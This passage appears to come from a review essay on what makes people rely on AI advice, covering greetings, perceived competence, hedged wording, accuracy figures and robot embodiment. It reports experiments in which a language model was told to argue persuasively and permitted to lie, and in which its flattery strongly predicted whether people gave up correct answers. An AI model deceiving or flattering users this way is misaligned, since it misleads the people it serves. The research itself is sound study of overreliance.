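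The two agents used the same phrases, but one began half of its replies with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" Players then rated each agent's warmth, competence and human-likeness, with one five-point question for each.

Players decided whether to let an agent answer for them before seeing its answer, so how plausible the answer looked could not affect their choice. The measure also differs from a switch rate, because players had no first answer to abandon.

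The greetings changed impressions much more than behaviour:

| | Warmth | Competence | Human-likeness | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five greetings | +33% | +8% | +5% | +1.7% |
| "I'm happy to help!" | +49% | +7% | +15% | +2.9% |
| "I can assist you with that." | +13% | +5% | −8% | +1.7% |

The greeting in the last row made the agent seem *less* humanlike, but reliance still rose by the average amount, which is hard to explain if human-likeness drives reliance. All of these effects on reliance are small. By comparison, in another experiment by Zhou and colleagues, players relied on phrases expressing certainty 95% of the time and on phrases expressing doubt about 10% of the time.

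This work is better known for a much larger number. In the published version of *REL-A.I*, which covers nine studies and 450 participants, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2025) write that polite greetings make people see a model as more competent and "in turn, rely 30% more" on it. In the 2024 version, the 30% is the gap in reliance between players grouped by how much more or less competent they found the greeting agent than the plain one. Players who thought it much more competent relied on it much more, but this is a correlation between a belief and a behaviour. The effect of the greeting itself, which the experimenters controlled, was 1.7%.

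### Competence, warmth and their overlap

Zhou and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in reliance each rating explained. Competence explained 33%, warmth 7% and human-likeness 6%. These figures add up to 46%, but the three ratings and a variable for the individual player together explained only 34%.

The total is smaller than the sum because the ratings overlap. Players who found an agent warm tended to find it competent too, so competence ratings already account for much of what warmth ratings predict. Adding ratings of warmth and humanlikeness to the competence ratings improves the prediction by at most one percentage point.

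Zhou and colleagues conclude that perceived competence is the dominating factor. This is right as a statement about prediction, but it doesn't mean that warmth has no influence. A greeting might make an agent seem warm, which might make it seem competent, which might lead players to rely on it. Warmth would then be essential to the effect, but a regression that holds competence constant would show almost no effect of warmth. The same figures would also appear if warmth did nothing and players simply rated warmth and competence similarly.

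The remaining 66% of the variation is unexplained. Zhou and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.96 between perceived competence and reliance, which would correspond to about 92% of the variation. This correlation seems to come from comparing the averages of groups of players, and averaging removes most of the differences between individuals. The 33% figure is therefore a better guide to how well a belief predicts what one person will do.

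Another experiment in the same paper shows that people may think an advisor less competent and still rely more on a particular statement from it. One agent mixed confident phrases with moderate ones such as "I think it's...", while the other mixed moderate phrases with doubtful ones. Players rated the doubtful agent as less competent (2.45 out of 5, against 3.35). But they relied on the same moderate phrases about five percentage points more often when the doubtful agent used them, presumably because "I think" sounds fairly sure from a speaker who usually hesitates. People's general opinion of an advisor is therefore only one of the things they use to decide whether to accept an answer.

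### The task and the questions

Perceived intelligence is especially likely to affect reliance on advice in a quiz about populations. The ten intelligence items included "knowing" and "memory", and someone who thinks ChatGPT knows a lot probably also thinks it knows the population of Germany. The result may therefore mostly reflect perceived competence at factual questions. It is weaker evidence that people follow a system because they think it can plan or make choices, which are also part of perceived intelligence.

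Colombatto and colleagues accept that the task matters. They chose a subject on which most people would find ChatGPT's knowledge helpful, and they suggest that a capacity for emotion might matter more than intelligence for advice about relationships or mental health. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) gives this some support. A chatbot's warmth and competence affected people's impressions of it more on personal topics than on objective ones, but the study did not measure whether anyone followed advice.

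Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, found that beliefs about ability also depend on the task. In one experiment, 52 people looked for a faint pattern in noisy images and could revise their answers after advice from another person or a computer algorithm. The two advisors were equally accurate, but participants rated the algorithm as more competent and changed their answers more often on its advice. Competence ratings correlated with advice-taking at 0.48, though this partly reflects the difference between person and algorithm, because each participant rated both. A different group saw no significant difference in competence between the two when the task was to recognise the emotion on a face. This group only watched, so the experiment does not show whose advice they would have taken.

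The wording and number of questions also affect the results. Colombatto and colleagues measured perceived consciousness with a single item, and they warn that subtler behavioural measures might reveal more complicated attitudes. A single item is noisy, and noise usually weakens a correlation. The noise could therefore hide part of a real link between perceived consciousness and switching, but it would be unlikely to turn a sizeable positive link into a slightly negative one. Perceived intelligence had a better chance of showing a link because it was averaged over ten items, which reduces noise.

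Zhou and colleagues used a single item to measure everything. Their players had very little basis for judging the agent's competence, since they never saw an answer. They may have taken "How competent was the agent?" to mean little more than "How sure of itself did it sound?"

### Which way the cause runs

These correlations all compare people with different beliefs, which the experimenters did not assign at random. People might follow an advisor because they think it is intelligent, or come to think so because they have followed it.

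Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, found evidence that confidence in an AI makes people more likely to seek its advice, and that receiving the advice increases their confidence. They asked 200 people to plan events such as a camping trip and a dinner party, and offered them a plan written by an AI system. People who asked for the plan already had more confidence in the AI, and their confidence rose further afterwards. In a second experiment with 300 people, the researchers randomly chose who received the plan. Receiving it increased confidence in the AI, even though the researchers had deleted a key step from each plan. Participants who relied on the plans wrote more detailed answers but often failed to notice the missing step.

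Reverse causation might also explain the result of the country quiz. Colombatto and colleagues reply that people who rated ChatGPT after the quiz thought it about as intelligent (60.3) as people who rated it before (58.5). This shows that the quiz did not raise the average rating, but switching a lot might still have led some people to rate ChatGPT higher, while resisting led others to rate it lower. Analysing only the 201 participants who gave their ratings first would avoid this problem.

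It would not address what happened before the experiment. Many participants had used chatbots for months, and those who had got into the habit of accepting their answers might have concluded that the chatbots were intelligent. However, people who used chatbots more often did not switch significantly more in the quiz, which counts against this explanation.

A third factor might produce both the belief and the behaviour, as habit did among the invented AI enthusiasts and sceptics. Someone who knows no geography may be impressed by anything that answers confidently and may also be quick to give up a guess. Or there may be a halo effect, in which one favourable impression influences every other judgment. The simplest halo effect, a general liking for the AI, fits *REL-A.I* better than the country quiz. Quiz participants who rated ChatGPT highly for happiness and hope followed it less, whereas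 a general liking should have led them to follow it more. A narrower enthusiasm for clever machines would still fit the results of both studies.

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, used short videos to change participants' beliefs about how intelligent language models are. They randomly assigned 604 American adults, none frequent users of these models, to watch a video presenting the models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch no video. Participants then answered eight difficult questions, such as whether lungs or skin contain more water. For each question, they were given an answer from a fictitious model called Theta, which was wrong half the time.

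The companion video made people credit language models with more ability to reason and know things, and also with more self-awareness and free will. It did not detectably change reliance. Participants gave the same answer as Theta 77% of the time after the companion video, 76% after no video, 75% after the machine video and 74% after the tool video. (This is agreement, not a switch rate, because nobody gave a first answer.)

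Yet within the same experiment, people who rated language models' cognitive abilities more highly agreed with Theta more often. Their ratings of its emotional capacities made no significant difference. Chen and colleagues thus repeated Colombatto and colleagues' positive result for intelligence but not their negative one for experience. When Chen and colleagues tried to raise perceived intelligence themselves, they found no effect.

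This is only weak evidence that the belief does not cause the reliance, because the expected effect is too small to detect reliably. Chen and colleagues report a coefficient that implies about 3 percentage points more agreement for each extra point of perceived cognitive ability on a seven-point scale. The companion video in their first study raised that rating by about half a point, so even if the belief were fully responsible for the difference in behaviour, the video should have increased agreement by only about 1.5 percentage points. The companion group did agree with Theta about 1.5 percentage points more often than the average of the other groups, but the uncertainty is several percentage points, so this could easily be chance.

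The machine video did not noticeably change people's beliefs about mental abilities in the first study. In the second, however, its viewers agreed with 57% of the answers in which Theta contradicted itself, compared with 62% across all groups. The video may have made them read more carefully without making them think the model was less intelligent.

A convincing test would need to change how intelligent users think the AI is by much more than half a point. Showing them an advisor's track record might achieve this. Colombatto and Fleming found that participants who had watched one algorithm outperform another still thought the first was more competent after the two had become equally accurate.

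## What makes an AI seem competent, and does that change reliance?

Telling people how often an advisor is right is the simplest way to change how competent it seems without changing its advice. Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019) did this in large randomised experiments, reported in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*. They told participants how accurate a model had been on past data, let them watch it make predictions, and counted how often they revised their own predictions to match. Both the stated accuracy and the accuracy participants observed affected their trust in the model, and the observed accuracy could change the effect of the stated accuracy. Jones and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Lu and Yin that also found that people relied more on systems described as more accurate.

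The experimenters randomly assigned the figure each participant saw, so general enthusiasm for AI can't explain the difference, though it might in the country quiz. This is good evidence that perceived competence causes reliance, at least on simple prediction tools.

People don't always interpret accuracy figures sensibly, though. In an experiment reported in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people tried to detect deception with a machine's help. They trusted its predictions more when told it was 87% accurate than when told nothing about its accuracy. Being told it was 50% accurate also increased their trust, even though that is no better than chance when there are two possible answers. Explaining the 50% figure as a frequency removed almost all of the increase. Perhaps people take any percentage as a sign that somebody has tested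 the machine and found it fit for use.

Other attempts to use accuracy figures have had little effect. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), which also concerns telling deceptive from genuine text, found that an accuracy statement did not significantly increase trust. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) used familiar analogies to explain a system's accuracy. These helped people understand the figure but did not necessarily improve how they relied on the system.

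Seeing a system succeed or fail seems to have a stronger influence. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared classifiers that were right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time and gave explanations of varying faithfulness. Users trusted each classifier more than any less accurate one, regardless of how faithful the explanations were.

All of these systems were classifiers or similar tools. Jones and colleagues write that no earlier study of persuasion by language models had systematically varied the model's stated or observed accuracy. Their own experiments vary observed accuracy, so researchers have largely not tested whether stating a chatbot's accuracy would change how much people rely on it.

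### What people expect of AI on a given task

Most users never see an accuracy figure, and have to guess from the subject whether an AI is likely to be good at it. The experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues, which labelled identical advice as human or AI, gives an idea of how much these guesses matter. It recorded how often participants noticeably changed their answer:

| Task | Advice labelled human | Advice labelled AI |
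|---|---|---|
| Art periods | 46.0% | 52.3% |
| Cities | 48.2% | 54.5% |
| Income levels | 41.8% | 47.5% |
| Sarcasm | 39.8% | 34.0% |

The label shifted behaviour by about 6 percentage points, in the direction of participants' expectations. Participants whose belief about the advisor was one standard deviation more favourable also had about 28% higher odds of using its advice. Among those who used the advice, this belief made no detectable difference to how far they moved toward it.

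People's confidence in their own answers was more strongly linked to whether they used the advice. When confidence was one standard deviation higher, the odds of using the advice were about 44% lower.

Vodrahalli and colleagues randomised the label but not participants' beliefs, and the link between those beliefs and reliance was unstable. When they repeated the art task and told participants that the advice was 65% or 95% accurate instead of 80%, the link disappeared at 65% and reversed at 95%. People may stop using their general expectations when given a very high or low accuracy figure for a particular advisor, or the original link may be less reliable than it looked. In a further test, 37 dermatologists decided whether to biopsy skin lesions, with advice from a real AI model. They changed their answers about equally often when the advice was labelled as human (29.8%) or AI (29.7%), although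 a modest difference could go undetected in a group this small.

Users also generalise from one ability to another. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* describes research by Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, who argue that people form beliefs about language models in the same way as they do about other people. For example, we might assume that a friend who is fussy about other people's grammar is also good at constructing sentences. Such assumptions can mislead users, because a model may have one ability without the others that usually accompany it in people.

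### A chatbot that is always right, or always wrong

Jones and colleagues tested what happens when users can learn about a chatbot from experience. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be at the same size. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched answers.

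In the first experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after each conversation. On the last question, which they had felt very unsure about, they switched 95% of the time if the assistant had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time and 61% if it had always been wrong. The assistant's record clearly affected their reliance, but even students who had just seen it fail four times in a row switched much more often than the 40% that Jones and colleagues would expect by chance.

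The second experiment was the same except that its 128 students never saw the correct answers. The differences disappeared, with switch rates of 90%, 88% and 89%.

The third experiment was a harder test. Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not, and to talk to the assistant or see only a hint stating its answer. The last question was now the one that each student had answered correctly with the *most* confidence, which averaged 95%. The assistant therefore always argued for a wrong answer, and every switch was a case of overreliance:

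| Feedback | Assistant's earlier record | Switched after conversation | Switched after hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Always right | 67% | 25% |
| Yes | Always wrong | 21% | 6% |
| No | Always right | 38% | 19% |
| No | Always wrong | 48% | 16% |

In the conversations with feedback, students were about three times as likely to follow the assistant with the perfect record. This is often sensible, since four correct answers are a good reason to listen to an advisor. But here it led two thirds of them to abandon a right answer they had been almost certain of. Perceived competence can thus cause people to rely on wrong advice, even when they have good evidence that the advisor is competent.

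Without feedback, the assistant that had always been wrong persuaded 48% of students, compared with 38% for the one that had always been right. This suggests that four wrong answers didn't make the assistant less persuasive when nobody told students the answers were wrong. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, so it doesn't show that bad assistants are more persuasive.

In the earlier conversations without feedback, however, students had noticed some difference between true and false arguments: the assistant persuaded them 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and only 48% when it argued for a falsehood. Yet those who had resisted the falsehoods followed the assistant just as readily at the end. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

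Students' ratings of the assistant also differed from their behaviour. In the second experiment, they thought the assistant that was always right had made fewer errors than the others (3.0 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale), but they relied on all of them about equally. In the first, students rated their likelihood of following the always-wrong assistant's advice in real life at only 2.5 out of 7, although 61% of them had just followed it. People may follow a persuasive argument even when they have a low opinion of the advisor making it.

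Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and is lost rather than gained. Their first experiment partly supports this. In the first conversation, before the assistant had any record, students who disagreed with it switched 56% to 80% of the time, depending on the group. But feedback also increased reliance where there was room. In the third experiment, students who learned that the assistant had been right every time switched in 67% of cases, compared with 38% for students who received no feedback on an equally accurate assistant.

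### When people can detect a false argument

Jones and colleagues pooled their experiments and found that whether the model was more persuasive when arguing for the truth depended on how confident participants were in their own answer. When participants were 50% confident, the model was about as persuasive arguing for a falsehood as for the truth, so people this unsure may still need feedback to tell the two apart. At 90% confidence, arguing for the truth gave the model an advantage of about 17 percentage points.

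This helps only to a limited extent, because people usually ask an AI about things they are unsure of, and 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable in physics, logic or probability were no better at resisting the model. Those who said they enjoyed effortful thinking resisted it somewhat more.

The researchers had told the model to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to lie. Ordinary chatbots usually make mistakes without trying to, and may defend them less skilfully. Participants also had no financial stake in their answers. These features probably raised the switch rates, but they applied to every group, so they are less likely to explain why feedback made such a difference.

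### Conversation and bare hints

Conversation was much more persuasive than a hint. In the third experiment, 42% of students switched after talking to the assistant, compared with 17% after reading its answer. The instructions also differed, as those for the hints mentioned "an experimental AI assistant", while those for the conversations apparently kept the neutral "an advisor". This seems unlikely to account for a gap of 25 percentage points.

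If people came to trust the assistant by talking to it, a good record should also have mattered more in conversation. Jones and colleagues found no significant sign of this in the switch rates. They think students may have treated the assistant's answer like any other clue, judging it by how useful it had proved, while the arguments persuaded them separately.

The result depends on the scale, though. With feedback, a good record raised the switch rate by 46 percentage points in conversation and by 19 for hints. The gap is smaller in odds, which the statistical test compared. A good record multiplied the odds of switching by about 8 in conversation and 5 for hints. In conversation, the record did have a significantly larger effect on the change in students' confidence, but only barely (p = 0.049). The experiment therefore leaves open whether talking to an assistant makes people give it more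 credit for being right.

### AI and human advisors

In the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues replaced some of the chatbots with other participants. All the advisors received the same instructions, and everyone taking advice saw the correct answers afterwards. Across all five conversations, participants ended up with the AI advisor's answer 83% of the time and the human advisor's 65% of the time. These figures include cases where participant and advisor had agreed from the start. On the last question, where the advisor always disagreed, the figures work out at about 71% for the AI and 49% for humans.

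This does not necessarily show a preference for advice from machines. The experimenters called every advisor "an advisor" and did not reveal which ones were human. Of the participants who had talked to the AI, 94% correctly identified it. Those who had talked to a person were only guessing, and 53% thought their advisor was an AI. These participants switched at similar rates whether or not they thought so (51% in one group and 47% in the other).

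The advisors' messages are therefore a better explanation than the label. The AI's messages were about four times as long as the humans', and it used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for humans. Even when their assigned answer was true, humans made false statements in 35% of conversations, such as that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall, compared with about 5% for the AI. The human advisors were also ordinary people recruited online who often had to defend an answer they had rejected, so an actual physicist might have done much better.

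A good record made participants more likely to take the AI's advice, but not the human advisors' advice. On the last question, participants switched to the AI's answer 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisors, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be chance. Jones and colleagues suggest that human advisors may not have received credit for being right because their explanations were poor. If so, people judge an advisor's competence by how it explains an answer as well as by whether the answer was correct.

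### Confident and hesitant wording

Wording can change reliance a lot when people have little else to judge by. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase. Small differences between similar phrases therefore mean little, but the gap between 4% and 96% is far too large to be noise.

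Confidence matters less when people know how accurate the system is. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) tested a model's stated accuracy, its observed accuracy and its confidence in each prediction together. According to *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), confidence had little effect on trust in that study, while both kinds of accuracy had a larger one. In *Misplaced Trust* (Suresh, Lao and Liccardi, 2020), 175 adults compared the sizes of crowds and identified similar-looking animals. They trusted wrong recommendations even on tasks they usually got right alone, and even when told that the system was not confident.

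Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I’m Not Sure, But*, tested hesitant wording on answers from an AI search engine. They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. The search engine was wrong on half of the questions. For some participants, half of its answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and for others with an impersonal version such as "It's not clear, but it seems like":

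| | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI, no hedging | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI, impersonal hedging | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI, first-person hedging | 74.8% | 72.8% |

First-person hedging significantly reduced participants' agreement with the AI and increased their accuracy, but it did not eliminate overreliance. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw a first-person hedge answered correctly 52% of the time, compared with 65% for people without AI.

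Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was as likely to be correct as an unhedged one. The hedges most likely improved accuracy by making participants check the answers. Participants who saw first-person hedges reported searching the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. Checking improves accuracy overall because people correct wrong answers and keep most of the right ones.

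Kim and colleagues also conclude that first-person hedges work better than impersonal ones, but the evidence for this is weak. Although only the first-person version differed significantly from no hedging, the two versions did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy. On individual answers, the impersonal hedge reduced agreement more, by 14 percentage points compared with 6. The first-person version did make people less willing to use the system again.

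In this experiment, an AI that expressed doubt in the first person did not seem more human. Ratings of how human it seemed, on items from the Godspeed questionnaire, averaged 3.00 out of 5 with first-person hedging and 3.07 with no hedging, a difference well within the margin of error. Participants' confidence in the AI's answers did fall, from 3.95 without hedging to 3.66 with it. First-person hedging seems to have had its effect by lowering perceived competence, although it is also a humanlike way to speak.

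*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) argues that models need to imitate some of the ways humans express doubt for users to understand and trust them. On this view, some humanlike language would help people avoid bad advice. This depends on the model expressing doubt in the right places, which Kim and colleagues could not test because their hedges were random.

### Matching the wording to the model's own confidence

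A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers, and these carry some information about which answers are correct, but users normally see only the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, studied what would happen if the text reflected those probabilities. In the experiments, 301 people read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each was right.

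The researchers measured how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, using the probability that a random right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a random wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The models' internal confidence scored about 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60, so most of the useful information in the models' confidence did not reach them.

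Steyvers and colleagues then took people's responses to answers worded with low, medium or high confidence, and kept only those where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. People's estimates became noticeably more accurate, but their own answers to multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most participants lacked the knowledge to find a better answer when they doubted the model's. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Unlike participants in the medical experiment, they were expected to rely on their own knowledge and the model's response, and a warning is much more useful to someone who can look the answer up.

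### Length, fluency and sources

Longer explanations also make an AI seem more accurate. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people were more confident in answers with long explanations than in answers with short ones, and least confident in answers that had only a phrase such as "I am sure". For the multiple-choice answers from GPT-3.5, the typical long explanation had 115 words and the typical short one had 34. The extra words did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 on this with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

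This is a clear case of a cue that raises perceived competence without indicating accuracy. The evidence about reliance is weaker, because the main measure was people's estimate of whether the model was right. Longer conversations don't necessarily persuade more, either. Jones and colleagues found little or no link between the number of messages and switching, and in their second experiment longer conversations went with slightly less switching.

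Fluency is harder to isolate, since a fluent answer is often also longer and better argued. The translation experiment by Mao and colleagues came closer, because readers rated an easy-to-read but unfaithful version of Marcus Aurelius as highly as a more faithful one. It measured readers' impressions but didn't test whether anyone followed advice.

Links to sources can have a similar effect. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reviews experiments in which access to sources helped people identify wrong answers, but notes that citations can increase trust even when they offer weak support. In the medical experiment, many participants seem to have read the titles of the links without opening them. One assumed the AI was right whenever a title gave the same answer.

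### Does fluent conversation make an AI seem capable or human?

A chatbot that discusses a physics puzzle for five minutes gives evidence of ability, because it has to understand questions and produce reasons. It also behaves like a person. Conversation could therefore increase reliance by making the chatbot seem competent or by making it seem humanlike, and comparing conversations with hints can't show which impression caused any increase.

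The experiment with human advisors favours competence over humanlike presentation as an explanation for reliance. Nearly all participants recognised the AI, yet it was still more persuasive than the human advisors, so they did not need to mistake it for a person to follow its advice. Its long, quickly written messages may have given it away, in which case fluency made it seem less human.

Participants may still have responded to the AI socially, as the theory that computers are social actors predicts. They rated it as more likeable than the human advisors, as well as more reliable and persuasive. Across all four experiments, flattery in the AI's opening message predicted whether participants switched better than any other tactic Jones and colleagues coded, including mathematics. The odds of switching were about 2.5 times as high when the message included flattery. The researchers did not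 assign flattery at random, so the model may have flattered people who were already easier to persuade, although the link remained after they accounted for how the participant had opened the conversation.

The arguments themselves may also have persuaded people, whatever they thought of the advisor. To separate these influences, an experimenter would have to give everyone the same arguments, present them to some participants as a friendly exchange and to others as an impersonal report, and vary the advisor's track record independently of the format.

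## Bodies and faces

Experimenters can test the effect of a robot's appearance by having it give the same advice from a humanlike body or a plain metal box. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that varied a robot's appearance in this way. The robot's advice had no value because it contradicted people at random about whether a site held enemies or civilians, but they usually switched to its answer. Its appearance made little or no difference.

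### A simulated drone strike

Participants flew simulated drone missions over 12 sites. At each site they saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each. Half the photographs were marked with a tick, meaning enemies, and half with a tilde, meaning civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its mark, and participants said from memory which mark it had carried and rated their confidence. The robot gave its own answer, and participants answered again, then chose whether to fire a missile.

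To make people take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the damage a drone strike does, and told them that sparing enemies would also lead to civilian deaths. The robot said its software could process such images but might make mistakes. In fact it could not process images, and simply disagreed with each participant on half of the sites. Participants never learned whether any answer was right.

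In the first experiment, about half of the 135 students sat two metres from RoboThespian, a life-sized humanoid robot with an expressive face and moving arms and fingers. The others saw an animated version of it, projected at the same height. Both versions gestured and commented on the students' choices with remarks such as "I don't agree".

Students switched their answers 58.3% of the time when the robot disagreed with them, but only 1.2% of the time when it agreed. Whether the robot was in the room or on the screen made no detectable difference to how often they switched after a disagreement. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but on the sites where the robot disagreed, their final answers were right only 53.8% of the time. If their first answers on those sites were about as good as elsewhere, they changed right answers to wrong ones about twice as often as the reverse, which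 means most of the switching was overreliance.

### Separating speech from the body

RoboThespian looked and talked like a person in both conditions, which may have hidden any effect of its physical presence. For the second experiment, Holbrook and colleagues recruited 423 American adults online and showed each of them one of three animated robots. The first was the same humanoid. The second, a motionless machine with cameras, made the same remarks in the same voice. The third looked like the second and explained the task aloud, but then gave its answers silently in a text box.

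| | Human-likeness (out of 5) | Intelligence (out of 5) | Switch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 2.61 | 4.00 | 67.9% |
| Speaking machine | 2.54 | 4.17 | 68.9% |
| Minimal machine | 2.30 | 3.97 | 65.1% |

The two machines looked the same, so the difference of 3.8 percentage points between them reflects responsive speech. The humanoid and the speaking machine made the same remarks, so the difference of 1 percentage point between them, in the machine's favour, reflects the humanoid's body, face and gestures. Speech also raised ratings of human-likeness by 0.24 points, while the humanoid body added only 0.07.

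Both differences in switching could be due to chance. Each robot contradicted its participants about 850 times, so the margin of error on a difference would be about 4.5 percentage points even if every decision were independent. Holbrook and colleagues report a statistically significant effect of humanlike presentation, which they call modest. But their test compares switching after the robot disagreed with switching after it agreed, so the result also depends on how often people changed an answer the robot had endorsed, which happened in about 2% of cases.

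The experiment is also a weak test of strongly humanlike design, because even the minimal machine had introduced itself by voice and the humanoid scored below the midpoint for human-likeness. A bigger contrast, such as between a convincing human face and plain text, might have had a bigger effect.

The results for participants' confidence were mixed. Those who kept their answer lost more confidence when the humanoid disagreed (10.6 points out of 100) than when the minimal machine did (7.1 points). This looks like social influence from the humanlike robot. But those who switched gained more confidence after following the minimal machine (6.8 points) than after following the humanoid (2.6 points), perhaps because the minimal machine seemed a better authority on images.

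### Perceived intelligence in the same experiments

After the missions, participants rated the robot on the Godspeed scales. In both experiments, those who rated it more intelligent switched more. A rating one standard deviation higher (about 0.7 points on the five-point scale) was associated with about 1.7 times the odds of switching in the first experiment and 1.9 times in the second. For an average participant in the second experiment, that is roughly the difference between switching in 67% and 79% of disagreements. Neither the robot's body nor its speech made nearly as large a difference.

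The comparison isn't quite fair because the researchers assigned the bodies at random but could not assign the beliefs. Participants also gave their ratings after 12 rounds of advice, so relying on the advice may have affected the ratings rather than the reverse, as may also be true in the country quiz.

Participants who thought the robot more intelligent also gained more confidence when it *agreed* with them. This counts against the idea that people were only being polite, because awkwardness about contradicting a robot can't explain added confidence when there was nothing to contradict.

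In the second experiment, Holbrook and colleagues also asked participants to rate how good the robot and they themselves were at this task. Participants gave the robot 3.78 out of 5 and themselves 2.85. The further they rated the robot above themselves, the more they switched. All the robots had claimed to be built for this kind of image, which may have raised their perceived competence more than any face could.

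In the first experiment, students who met the physical robot rated it slightly more intelligent than those who saw the projection (4.09 against 3.86), but no more humanlike. They did not switch detectably more often. Based on the correlation between intelligence ratings and switching, the higher rating should have raised the switch rate by only 4 or 5 percentage points, and the experiment's margin of error was at least 7. The result is therefore compatible with perceived intelligence having its full expected effect or no effect.

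### Robots in the same room

Other researchers have found that physical presence matters. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues in which a robot suggested odd actions, such as throwing books into the trash. People were more likely to comply when the robot was in the room than when it appeared on a screen. *The benefit of being physically present*, a survey of 33 experiments, concluded that robots were more persuasive and made a better impression in person than on a screen. But it assessed only the direction of the results, so a tiny effect counted as much as a large one.

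When a robot asks someone to throw away a book, there is no right answer, so the robot's competence hardly matters, and refusing may feel ruder if the robot is physically present. In the drone task, participants had a factual question to answer, and the robot's location was no evidence of whether it had read the image correctly. Physical presence may therefore increase compliance with requests without much increasing reliance on advice, although nobody seems to have compared the two directly.

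On average, people do not appear to find a robot in the room more humanlike than one on a screen or in virtual reality. *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?* (Esterwood, Guan and colleagues, 2025) pooled experiments that compared them and found no significant difference in human-likeness (12 studies), social presence (12) or engagement (10). The studies varied a good deal, so physical presence may still matter for some robots and some tasks. The paper did not pool results on trust.

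### Trust after mistakes

Participants in the drone experiments got no feedback, so they never saw the robot fail. A humanlike appearance might matter more once an advisor starts making mistakes. *Almost human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) tested this in three experiments in which advice from a computer, an avatar or a human gradually became less reliable. Trust held up better when the advisor was more humanlike, an effect that de Visser and colleagues call trust resilience. The effect was larger when people were more uncertain. When the advisors tried to repair trust as a person would, the differences between them largely disappeared.

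If this is right, a face could increase overreliance even if it doesn't change how people treat good advice, because users would be slower to notice or act on a decline in the advisor's accuracy. This would also fit the older finding that people forgive a machine's errors less readily than a human's, perhaps because they expect a computer to be right every time and take a single error as proof that it is broken.

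The effect has not been easy to reproduce. In a later replication, 60 people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words with advice from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. The reliability of each advisor fell in steps from 100% to zero. Trust declined differently across the advisors, but the researchers found little evidence that trust in any of them was resilient.

Humanlike behaviour could even make errors more damaging. Criminal Law Library Blog's *When Humanlike Robots Make Mistakes* describes August 2026 research, mainly from Drexel University, on humanoid robots that nod, gesture and make eye contact. It suggests that people may react to an expressive robot's mistake as a social violation as well as a technical failure.

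A robot's reaction to its own mistake may also affect trust. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment in which people found a robot more trustworthy when it made an obvious error and responded with humanlike emotion than when it made no error and stayed neutral. The proposed explanation was that the reaction showed the robot understood what it had done. If so, the face and voice raised trust by making the robot seem intelligent, and the experiment supports both perceived intelligence and humanlike presentation as causes of reliance.

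### Stated trust and actual decisions

A humanlike appearance may affect only trust or only reliance, so experiments that measure both are the most useful here. Kulms and Kopp (2019), in *More human-likeness, more trust?*, had people work towards a shared goal with an advisor that was a computer, a virtual character or a human. People reported more trust in the more humanlike advisors, but whether they adopted the advice depended only on its quality.

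Perceived consciousness showed the same split between trust and reliance in the country quiz. If a face mainly makes an AI seem warmer, it would raise trust ratings but do little to help people judge whether an answer is correct.

People can also believe an advisor whose looks they dislike. *Do not fear your robot overlords*, a thesis with two experiments, showed people a video of a crime and then a witness statement containing false information. The statement supposedly came from a robot that looked human, robotic or a blend of the two. The robot's appearance did not affect how far the statement misled people, even when the experimenter drew their attention to how much they trusted it.

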